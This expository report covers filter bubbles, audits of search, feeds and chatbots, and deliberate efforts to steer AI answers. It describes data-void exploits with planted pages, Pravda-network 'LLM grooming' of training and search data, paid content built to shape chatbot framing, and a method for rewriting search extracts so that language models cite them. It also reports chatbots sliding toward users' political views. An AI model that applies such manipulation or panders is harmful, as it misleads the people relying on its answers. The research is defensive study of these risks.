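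The study found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, which suggests that a platform could rank hostile posts lower without losing much engagement. It also shows that researchers can test a feed without the company's consent. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that experiments on working platforms have generally required cooperation that companies rarely give. However, the browser extension works only on desktop computers and can only rearrange what X has already sent.

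### Slanted video recommendations

Some people worry that each video YouTube recommends leads to a more partisan one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They built a site that imitated YouTube and controlled its recommendations, so the experiments were closer to a realistic laboratory study than to a test of YouTube itself. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, and then answered questions about their views.

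More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. The short session can't fully explain this, because chatbots instructed to persuade have shifted opinions in about nine minutes. Unlike those chatbots, a recommender system only offers videos, which viewers can ignore and which don't respond to their objections. But one session is too short to test the explanation that Gauthier and colleagues propose for X, because people don't have time to build up a list of followed accounts that keeps supplying similar material. The result applies to short-term exposure, as the paper's title indicates.

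### Removing AI Overviews from Google

Researchers can also use browser extensions to experiment on Google's results page. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US in January 2026 and recorded their searches for two weeks. The trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), listed a target of about 1,500. One group of 396 people used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

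Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. When one appeared, people clicked on 0.38 websites per search on average, compared with 0.61 when the extension had removed it, so the overview reduced clicks by 38%. The share of searches that ended without a click to any outside website was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. In a later summary for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

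Searches that did not trigger an overview serve as a check, because the extension had nothing to remove from those pages. On these searches, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66). Based on the figures for ordinary searches, AI Overviews reduced visits to websites by about 10 per 100 searches of all kinds, or about 15%. People in the two groups made about the same number of searches, so extra searching did not make up for the lost visits.

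Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Removing an overview from the top raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while removing one from lower down made no difference. But Google may place overviews differently for different kinds of query, so this comparison doesn't prove that moving an overview down the page would restore the clicks.

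The trial did not measure whether AI Overviews changed what people believed, and the 38% fall in clicks does not show whether they did. Someone who reads only an accurate overview may end up believing the same thing as someone who also opens the pages behind it. If the overview omits an important qualification, the person who reads only the overview may be misled. But opening more pages does not always help, since Aslett and colleagues found that searching could make false news stories seem more credible, especially when the results were of low quality.

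Removing the overviews did not affect how easily people felt they could find information or how good they thought the results were. But a person with a wrong answer can be just as satisfied as one with a right answer, so these ratings don't show whether people were correctly informed. Agarwal and Sen also found that people who clicked stayed on the websites for about as long in both groups, which again measures attention rather than belief.

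One-sided summaries shifted attitudes in Xu, Dash and colleagues' laboratory experiment, but participants saw them on an invented page where they could not click on anything. Agarwal and Sen studied real searches but did not ask participants about the subjects they were searching for. Researchers could combine the two approaches by hiding AI Overviews from a random group and then testing what participants had learned about the topics they looked up. They would need many participants, because people search for different things and most searches have nothing to do with a disputed question.

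## Audits of what search, feeds and chatbots show to different people

In an audit, researchers test a working system from outside, by sending it inputs they choose or by recording what it shows to real users. Audits are the main way to test the first half of the filter-bubble hypothesis, that personalisation narrows the range of views each person sees. They can cover far more queries and accounts than a field experiment, usually without the company's help. But what appears on a screen depends on the user's choices as well as on the system, and some audit designs separate these two influences better than others.

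### How to audit a personalised system

Test accounts give researchers the most control. They set up software-run accounts that differ in one respect, such as which politicians they follow, and compare what each account is shown. Apart from chance, any difference in the results comes from how the system responds to that variation. But a test account may not behave like any real person. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that some audits have assumed viewing far more extreme than any real user's.

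Volunteers can also donate records of what they saw or clicked, often through a browser extension. These show real behaviour, but a record of clicks leaves out whatever the system offered and the user ignored, as well as what the user would have done without the recommendation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. The click counts as caused by the recommendation, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. In earlier counts of this kind, recommenders accounted for 10% to 30% of websites' activity, which is probably too high.

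A chatbot's answers depend on the conversation so far, so researchers have a second language model play a user with particular views and talk to the chatbot. They can repeat the conversation a hundred times, which helps because the answers vary by chance. However, the results depend partly on how the researchers instructed the simulated user. Researchers use related methods to look for state propaganda in AI answers and to check whether the cited sources support those answers.

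### Google results shown and results chosen

Three of the researchers who had tested warnings on biased rankings later helped measure what Google shows people. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, published in *Nature* in 2023, asked volunteers to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. The extension saved the results pages shown to each person, 227,659 of them from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people opened and which sites they visited overall.

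The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats in a panel of Twitter users shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows how far apart the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were on this scale.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| In the results people opened | 0.106 | 0.096 |
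| In all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap between opposing partisans' browsing was equal to the distance between Fox News and Breitbart on this scale, while the gap in what Google showed them was less than a third as large. Differences in users' age, other characteristics and search terms largely explained the gap in Google's results. Google was therefore showing opposing partisans largely the same news sites, but they chose different ones to visit. Unreliable news sites appeared on 0.72% of results pages in 2020, and about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of visits to such sites.

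This is good evidence against a political filter bubble in Google Search at that time. However, each score applies to a whole website, so the results would not show whether the two sides saw different articles from the same newspaper.

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports a similar result. It uses browsing records to measure how politically mixed each news site's visitors were, based on the variance of their positions on a scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. This is weaker evidence about what any one person sees, because a site with a mixed audience can still have readers who each visit only that site. Both studies predate AI Overviews.

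### YouTube bots that stop following the user

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to find out what people would have watched if they had accepted YouTube's recommendations. They used real viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same viewing data on each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one chose the top "up next" suggestion, one chose a random video from the sidebar and one chose a random video from the homepage.

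Suppose, for example, that 20 of the person's next 60 videos came from far-right channels, while a bot that followed YouTube's recommendations got 8 such videos out of 60. An ordinary bot audit would record only the 8 and might conclude that YouTube pushes people to the far right. Comparing the two shows that this person would have watched fewer far-right videos by following the recommendations.

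Across the 125 histories the researchers tested, bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the homepage, and they took longer to fade after a longer history.

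The real histories came from people already using YouTube, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the researchers attribute to the user. The study also covers only centrist and far-right viewers, and only the period after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, so it can't show whether older worries about YouTube were wrong at the time. *PNAS* published the study in 2024, and later work is consistent with it, including Liu and colleagues' experiments with slanted video recommendations.

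X gave a different result. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), researchers ran test accounts on X during the 2024 US election. Each followed only a few moderately partisan politicians and news outlets, and like-minded accounts soon filled their recommendations. The three accounts that X boosted most for right-leaning users, compared with politically balanced users, all belonged to right-wing commentators or influencers. X had little information about the test accounts except whom they followed, so a real user with other interests might see a more varied feed. Still, the result suggests that a filter bubble of exposure can exist on one platform and not on another.

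### Which posts Twitter amplified

Audits of amplification ask whether ranking gives some posts a larger audience than they would otherwise have. Twitter could answer this unusually well, because when it introduced ranking in 2016 it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample who had the ranked feed. Most of the team worked at Twitter, and *PNAS* published the study in 2022. They defined amplification as

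amplification = (share of ranked users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological users who saw them) − 1

so that 0% means equal reach and 100% means double. They applied it to tweets by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the seven, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada the figures were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the UK they were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was too small to distinguish from chance. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

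Individual politicians on the right did not gain significantly more than those on the left. This is consistent with the party-level finding because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 10 users in 100 in a chronological feed, with no users in common, and each double their reach to 20 in a ranked one. If the ranked feed shows both politicians to the same 20 people, the party's combined reach stays at 20 and its amplification is 0%. If it shows them to different people, the party reaches 40 and its amplification is 100%. The party-level finding is therefore about how many different people saw at least one tweet from a party's politicians. It doesn't show that the software favoured individual right-wing tweets, and the researchers did not establish what caused the difference.

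Later data partly support the finding. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X in 2023, ranking raised the share of conservative posts by about 17% and the share of liberal posts by only 3%. But those users were American, and Twitter had changed owners between the two sets of data.

Measuring reach reveals little about what the amplified posts were like. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from the accounts they followed, mixed the two sets together, and asked the person about each tweet.

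The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, so a typical one was angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but the ranked political tweets less. Ranking by predicted reactions therefore gave them political posts they would not have asked for.

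Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what each person said they wanted. The new feed was less hostile, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking users what they want might make a feed less hostile but more one-sided, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

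*Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) also supports the finding about hostility. It estimates that, among tweets with low-credibility content, highly toxic ones were amplified 9.9 percentage points above the baseline in one dataset and 15.2 points above it in another. The study had no random comparison group, so toxic tweets may also have spread further for other reasons.

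### Chatbots that adapt to the user's politics

Users can reveal their politics to a chatbot through the conversation itself. In January and February 2026, James Bisbee and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested ChatGPT and Grok in a study, *AI Pandering*, that appeared in March. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in three tones of voice. These simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology outright. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times.

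*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot fixed factual questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" in more than 85% of cases after talking to a centrist or liberal user, but in only about 60% to 70% after talking to a far-right user. Grok's figure fell from about 75% to 65%.

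However, ChatGPT gave nearly everyone the same answers about the main cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good, and Grok's answers on these questions varied only slightly. The softer answers about voting weren't necessarily false. One typical answer was that there is no credible evidence of widespread fraud, which is accurate but may leave a suspicious reader with more doubt than a flat "no" would.

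The researchers told the simulated users to persuade the chatbot, so the test doesn't fully separate the chatbot's pandering to a user's identity from its giving way in an argument. They did confirm that the simulated users rarely gave way themselves. They describe their estimates as upper limits, because real people express their politics less clearly and consistently than the simulated ones.

An earlier MIT audit of 16 million chatbot answers about an election also found that steering could change the answers, according to Fortune (2025). Sarah Cen, one of the researchers, suggested that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape it. The Vanderbilt results suggest a problem with this, since ChatGPT and Grok picked up the user's politics from conversation.

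### Voting advice in Japan

The largest audit of voting advice outside the United States took place in the last week of Japan's election campaign in February 2026. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) invented voters who differed in gender, region, urban or rural home, and view on one policy issue. They submitted 36,300 of these profiles to five models: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could also search X. Each model had to search the web and choose one of eleven parties.

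At their strongest, policy views shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender and other personal characteristics shifted them by 0.5 to 7. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. For example, a voter who opposed amending the constitution was 37 to 98 points more likely to get that recommendation than one who mentioned no policy, depending on the model. But left-leaning views on the consumption tax and foreign workers hardly changed how often the models recommended the party.

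When the voter gave no policy view, three of the models recommended the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of cases and the other two usually refused to answer, so the models did not lean left by default either.

Recommending a party that wants to keep the pacifist constitution to a voter who wants the same is reasonable, but that doesn't explain why the models so seldom recommended the Social Democrats or Reiwa, a small left-wing party, though both held the same position. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini also sent many voters who wanted closer ties with China to the Communists, although that party had taken neither side and the Social Democrats supported closer ties. The task may account for part of the concentration, because if three parties fit equally well and the model must name one, a slight preference can produce nearly unanimous advice.

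Miyazaki and Hall attribute the result to the Communist Party publishing its newspaper, *Akahata*, on an open website while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' crawlers. The models then use party material in place of independent reporting, and often misidentify it as journalism. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from the Stanford centre that covers Japan, presents this as the reason for the result. It recommends that election commissions publish party positions in machine-readable form, and that newspapers consider negotiating access with AI companies.

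The citation data support the explanation only in part. GPT-5 Mini fits it well, since party websites, mostly the Communists', were the most common kind of source in 42% of its answers, and newspapers in only 13%. But both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, in 48% and 41% of answers, and they had the largest shifts towards the Communists on the constitution. If newspapers were blocking AI systems, the blocks did not stop Grok from citing them. Gemini gave links in only 0.1% of its answers, so there is almost no citation data for it. The paper also gives different link counts for the same websites in its text and in a chart.

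The test of whether models can recognise journalism doesn't show that a wrong label changed any voting advice, because the researchers asked the models to label websites as news or public relations in a separate task. The researchers also accept that calling *Akahata* news isn't simply an error, because it looks and reads like an ordinary newspaper.

Miyazaki and Hall's own follow-up in March provides the strongest evidence against the explanation. They repeated the test with web search turned off, and all four of the earlier models they retested still recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, though the effect was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among newer models, left-leaning views raised Communist recommendations in GPT-5.4 by 56 points with search and 60 without it. In Claude Opus 4.6, the increases were 43 points with search and 42 without it. Search therefore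 can't be the main cause in these models. The open website may still have contributed if the models learned from it in training, but the citations can't show that.

An audit of shopping advice suggests how training could affect even answers that rely on search. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put the same Italian shopping questions to three AI search systems with search on and off, and with and without a description of the buyer. Well-known brands had an advantage with search off, and turning search on did not remove that advantage. The researchers could see the queries that GPT-5.5 wrote before it received any web results, so a brand named in the first query must have come from the model's training or the user's prompt. Something similar could have happened in Japan if the models produced the Communist Party's name from training and then searched for its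 website. Recording their queries would test this better than counting their links.

### How varied are the answers?

In Japan, models from competing companies gave similar advice, which is a different problem from a filter bubble. A filter bubble shows different people different things, while similar AI answers could give everyone the same narrow selection. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how narrow it is. They asked 27 language models about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded requests for each, and used software to break 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. They then grouped claims that meant the same thing and calculated

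diversity = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

where p is each distinct claim's share of all the claims. The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of what it says and the other three for 1% each, its diversity is only about 1.2.

By this measure, the top 40 Google results for each topic were more diverse than the output of any model. They scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% higher than GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, at 2,621. Letting models retrieve documents raised their average from about 940 to 1,600. Newer versions were more diverse in most model families, though larger models scored lower than smaller ones. For topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language Wikipedia.

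The comparison covers what the two sources make available, not what a typical user sees, since few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways. Someone who reads only the first search result might learn less than someone who reads one long AI answer. The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), avoids this by counting only valid answers, and it found that leading models often repeated a small, familiar set of them.

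### From exposure to belief

Data on exposure can rule out some explanations of why people disagree. If strong Republicans and strong Democrats get nearly the same news sites from Google, then politically personalised results are unlikely to be driving them apart. The results could still influence everyone in the same way. In the ten-article example, everyone who used the search engine could see the same five one-sided articles. An audit that compared users would find no difference, although all of them might have ended up 89% confident.

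The political balance of what people see is also a poor guide to how their views will change. X's ranked feed moved people to the right in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, although it contained more liberal posts than conservative ones. Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring attitudes by asking participants how each tweet made them feel. The ranked tweets made people feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side, but Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in such feelings after seven weeks.

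To estimate an effect on belief, researchers need to know both how much exposure differs and how much a given exposure changes people's minds. Suppose ChatGPT, when asked about a claim of illegal voting, gives a flat "no" to 65% of far-right users and 85% of centrists, and a softer answer makes a reader 5 percentage points more likely to believe the claim. The difference in answers would then add 0.20 × 5, or 1 percentage point, to the gap in belief between the two groups. The 20-point difference is a rough estimate from the audit, but the 5 points are invented, and finding the real number would take an experiment with people.

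## Cases of deliberate steering by governments, marketers and owners

An audit can show that a system favors one side without showing that anyone intended it. The Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, for instance, may have appeared in AI answers only because it was free to read. In other cases, contracts, leaked plans or a company's own admissions show that someone tried to change what people see. Researchers know much less about how many people saw the result, and almost nothing about whether it changed their minds.

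### Data voids

Outsiders can most easily influence searches on topics that few reliable pages cover, known as data voids. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) uses Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd's list of the ways these voids arise. A void can open when news breaks and reporters have published nothing yet, when someone coins a new term, or when reputable writers stop using an old one. Two phrases for the same scandal can lead to separate sets of pages. Some loaded questions have no good answer online because no serious source discusses the subject in those words.

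Guerra and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks an AI assistant whether "Ulvexa", an invented supplement, is safe for a child. The seller has written all the available material about it, so a parent who read every page would be no better off. In the ten-article example, by contrast, fair evidence existed, but the search engine showed a skewed part of it. An ordinary results page for Ulvexa might look odd because it listed a few obscure blogs and no hospital or newspaper, but a fluent answer hides that warning sign.

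Researchers created 56 data voids (topics with few good sources), published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page turned up in 31% of tests, nearly always with a citation. Only about 27% of the answers that drew on it carried a warning. Sceptical questions helped slightly, and the researchers found no large difference between the three assistants. The topics were chosen for their lack of good sources, so the 31% doesn't measure how often people come across planted pages in ordinary use.

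### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter the network's sites out of their training data. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network copies its articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own.

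Several monitoring groups concluded that the network aimed its articles at AI systems rather than human readers. They call this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The articles could influence an assistant by entering its training data or by turning up when it searches the web.

The evidence of intent is partly indirect. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people in Moscow were discussing the idea, but it doesn't show who set the Pravda network's aims.

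*Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from a different operation, run by the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. One plan for Germany recorded 200,000 web pages already created and set a goal of using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. Another proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, with pro-Russian material in its most-read pages, two months before the June 2026 election. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company had recently suspended.

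These files are strong evidence that the agency wanted to influence chatbots but weak evidence that it succeeded, because a contractor has an incentive to impress its client. The Armenian prime minister won decisively after Russian operators targeted him with false stories, though he may still have lost votes because of them.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested ten chatbots on claims the Pravda network had spread and reported that 33% of answers repeated them. In a separate test that April, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

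Researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. How often the chatbots cited Pravda sites depended heavily on the question.

| Source of the questions | Number of questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
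|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Well-known claims that major media have debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

An audit that tested only well-known claims, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, would have found no Pravda citations, while one that tested only obscure claims, such as that the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia, would have found a Pravda citation rate of 11%.

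The difference in questions can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate on those questions would have been 13%, far below NewsGuard's 33%.

The results also depend on which chatbots are tested. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 false answers, so without it the rate would have been about 2%. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including several that Alyukov and colleagues did not, such as those of Mistral and Perplexity, and a few weak ones could have raised the average a good deal.

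Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of scoring chatbots as having repeated a false claim when they had mentioned it only to flag it as disinformation. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, writes in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that the chatbots repeated the claims "as fact". NewsGuard's report did not include its full set of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

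Later audits show that results can depend heavily on how answers are scored. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Both models repeated a contested claim in about 70% of answers, but that figure includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. Answers to the same question can also vary by chance. When asked eight times whether Russia had captured a certain Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes answered yes and sometimes answered that there was no evidence of it.

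According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos analysed how 3,000 answers from five models handled claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About 17% of the answers supported or strengthened the claims, 52% refuted them, and 31% used them without mentioning their source. The failure rate is therefore about 17%, or 48% if the answers that omitted the source count as failures.

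| Audit | Claims tested | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Spread by the Pravda network | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure | Supported the claim | 5% |
| InternetUA on Demos, July 2026 | From one sanctioned outfit | Supported or strengthened the claim | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Chosen for lack of coverage | Repeated the claim, even with a caveat | about 70% |

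None of these percentages estimates how often an ordinary user meets Russian propaganda, because the researchers chose every question with propaganda in mind.

### Deliberate flooding or a lack of good sources?

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain their results better than grooming does. They argue that if flooding the web had worked, Pravda sites should have appeared in answers of all kinds, not just those about obscure claims. They also point out that the network copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover the subject, which suggests that its operators aren't looking for gaps in coverage.

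The two explanations overlap more than this suggests, because a false story can create a void in reliable coverage that flooding then fills. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen who had supposedly died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Reliable sources had published nothing about the death because it had not happened, and several chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create a void on purpose, but their test can't show how often this happens. Their argument is strongest against the claim that the volume of propaganda has changed chatbots' answers in general.

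The Pravda network also makes up a small part of what chatbots cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of 300 answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. That share of answers rose from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

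The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), fits neither explanation well. It analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied 1% of the citations to these sources, and openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest.

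These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a shortage of other pages can't be the main reason. They also didn't become more common as the election approached, as they might have in a coordinated campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mostly blame the way assistants choose sources in each language. Russian state media openly publish a great deal in Russian, and an assistant that searches in Russian will find it. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely showed voters that a source was state-owned.

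Blocking the network's sites may therefore achieve little. By May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other unreliable sources, according to Sadeghi, who describes a NewsGuard product that helps AI companies filter such stories. GDI tested a list of 191 blocked sites on Claude, and those sites nearly disappeared from its search results. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, but there were too few answers to show whether the list made any difference.

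### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Most of these audits did not test ordinary search on the same questions, so they can't show whether a person would have done better without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, makes that comparison. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. In one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled.

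In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR also collected the search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI summaries that all but Yandex placed above the results.

NPR checked whether each AI answer began accurately or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, and the remaining quarter includes the muddled answers.

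To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only failures to challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. This rule was generous to the search engines, since a single sound link was enough to pass, even if the user would have clicked on a different one. The chatbots still failed less often. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, whose results may have made the search average look worse.

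The AI summaries were worse at debunking false stories than both chatbots and ordinary search results, although they too debunked most of them overall. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. This weaker performance matters because AI summaries reach far more people than chatbots do.

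Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. The first objection is partly fair for muddled answers. Meta AI, for example, repeated an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and credited it to a French magazine that had never published it. The answer said there was no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, so a hurried reader would have missed the warning and been misled. Google is also right that the questions are rare, which limits what the test can show about everyday searches, but their rarity doesn't excuse a wrong answer to someone who has heard a rumour and wants to check it.

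All the questions were in English, which probably helped the chatbots, given the Latvian results. The test also can't show whether chatbots have improved since NewsGuard's 33% result, because NewsGuard used different claims, chatbots and scoring.

In another NewsGuard audit from the same month, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. The audit counted these refusals as failures, although a refusal leaves a false belief uncorrected without teaching anyone a new one.

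### Writing for AI answers

Governments also hire marketing firms to influence what chatbots say. Responsible Statecraft reports on a $6 million contract between Israel and a firm called Clock Tower X, under which the firm was to create websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This is unusually direct evidence of intent because the client and the firm put the aim in writing.

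*Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) describes a second project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which the advertising firm Piro runs with Israeli funding. The institute published more than 100 articles in under a month, all with questions as headlines and no named authors. A detection tool classified all three articles Gault tested as AI-written. The institute's site includes a file designed to help language models read it, and Piro sells a service for shaping how AI presents a client's story.

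Some of what such a site publishes may be true. Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was asked 20 questions about an antisemitic conspiracy theory and refuted the theory every time. But accurate articles can still give a skewed picture if one side of a conflict has paid for their selection.

The institute states at the foot of every page who distributes its material, and Piro files reports with the US Justice Department, so visitors to the site can find out who is behind it. Someone who reads an AI answer based on the site may not learn this, because the assistant can use a paragraph and leave out the notice. By Susser and colleagues' definition, an influence that was open on the web page could become hidden in the answer, even if the publisher obeyed every disclosure rule. It is unclear whether this has happened, because the contract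 and the articles show what Israel paid for but not how many AI answers used the material.

Companies have commercial reasons to do the same. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to rank higher. Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, tested whether a language model consistently prefers some search results over others. The model had to cite three of the seven to ten results for each of 90 shopping searches. Smirnov repeated each search seven times with changes such as a different order, different instructions or a different model. In 48 of the 90 searches, at least one result was cited all seven times, compared with fewer than two searches expected if the choice had been random.

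This doesn't prove the bias Smirnov claims, since a result that best fits the query ought to win every time. Smirnov then trained a small model to rewrite the short extracts that accompany search results, and in most cases this made the language model more likely to choose them. The rewriting worked only when the small model could see the competing extracts, so success depended on looking better than the alternatives. The test used a simplified imitation of an AI overview, and commercial systems may be harder to influence.

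If the effect carries over, answers could cite the best-presented page instead of the best-informed one. Readers would have no way to notice, because the cited page would still be real and relevant.

### Advertising in assistants

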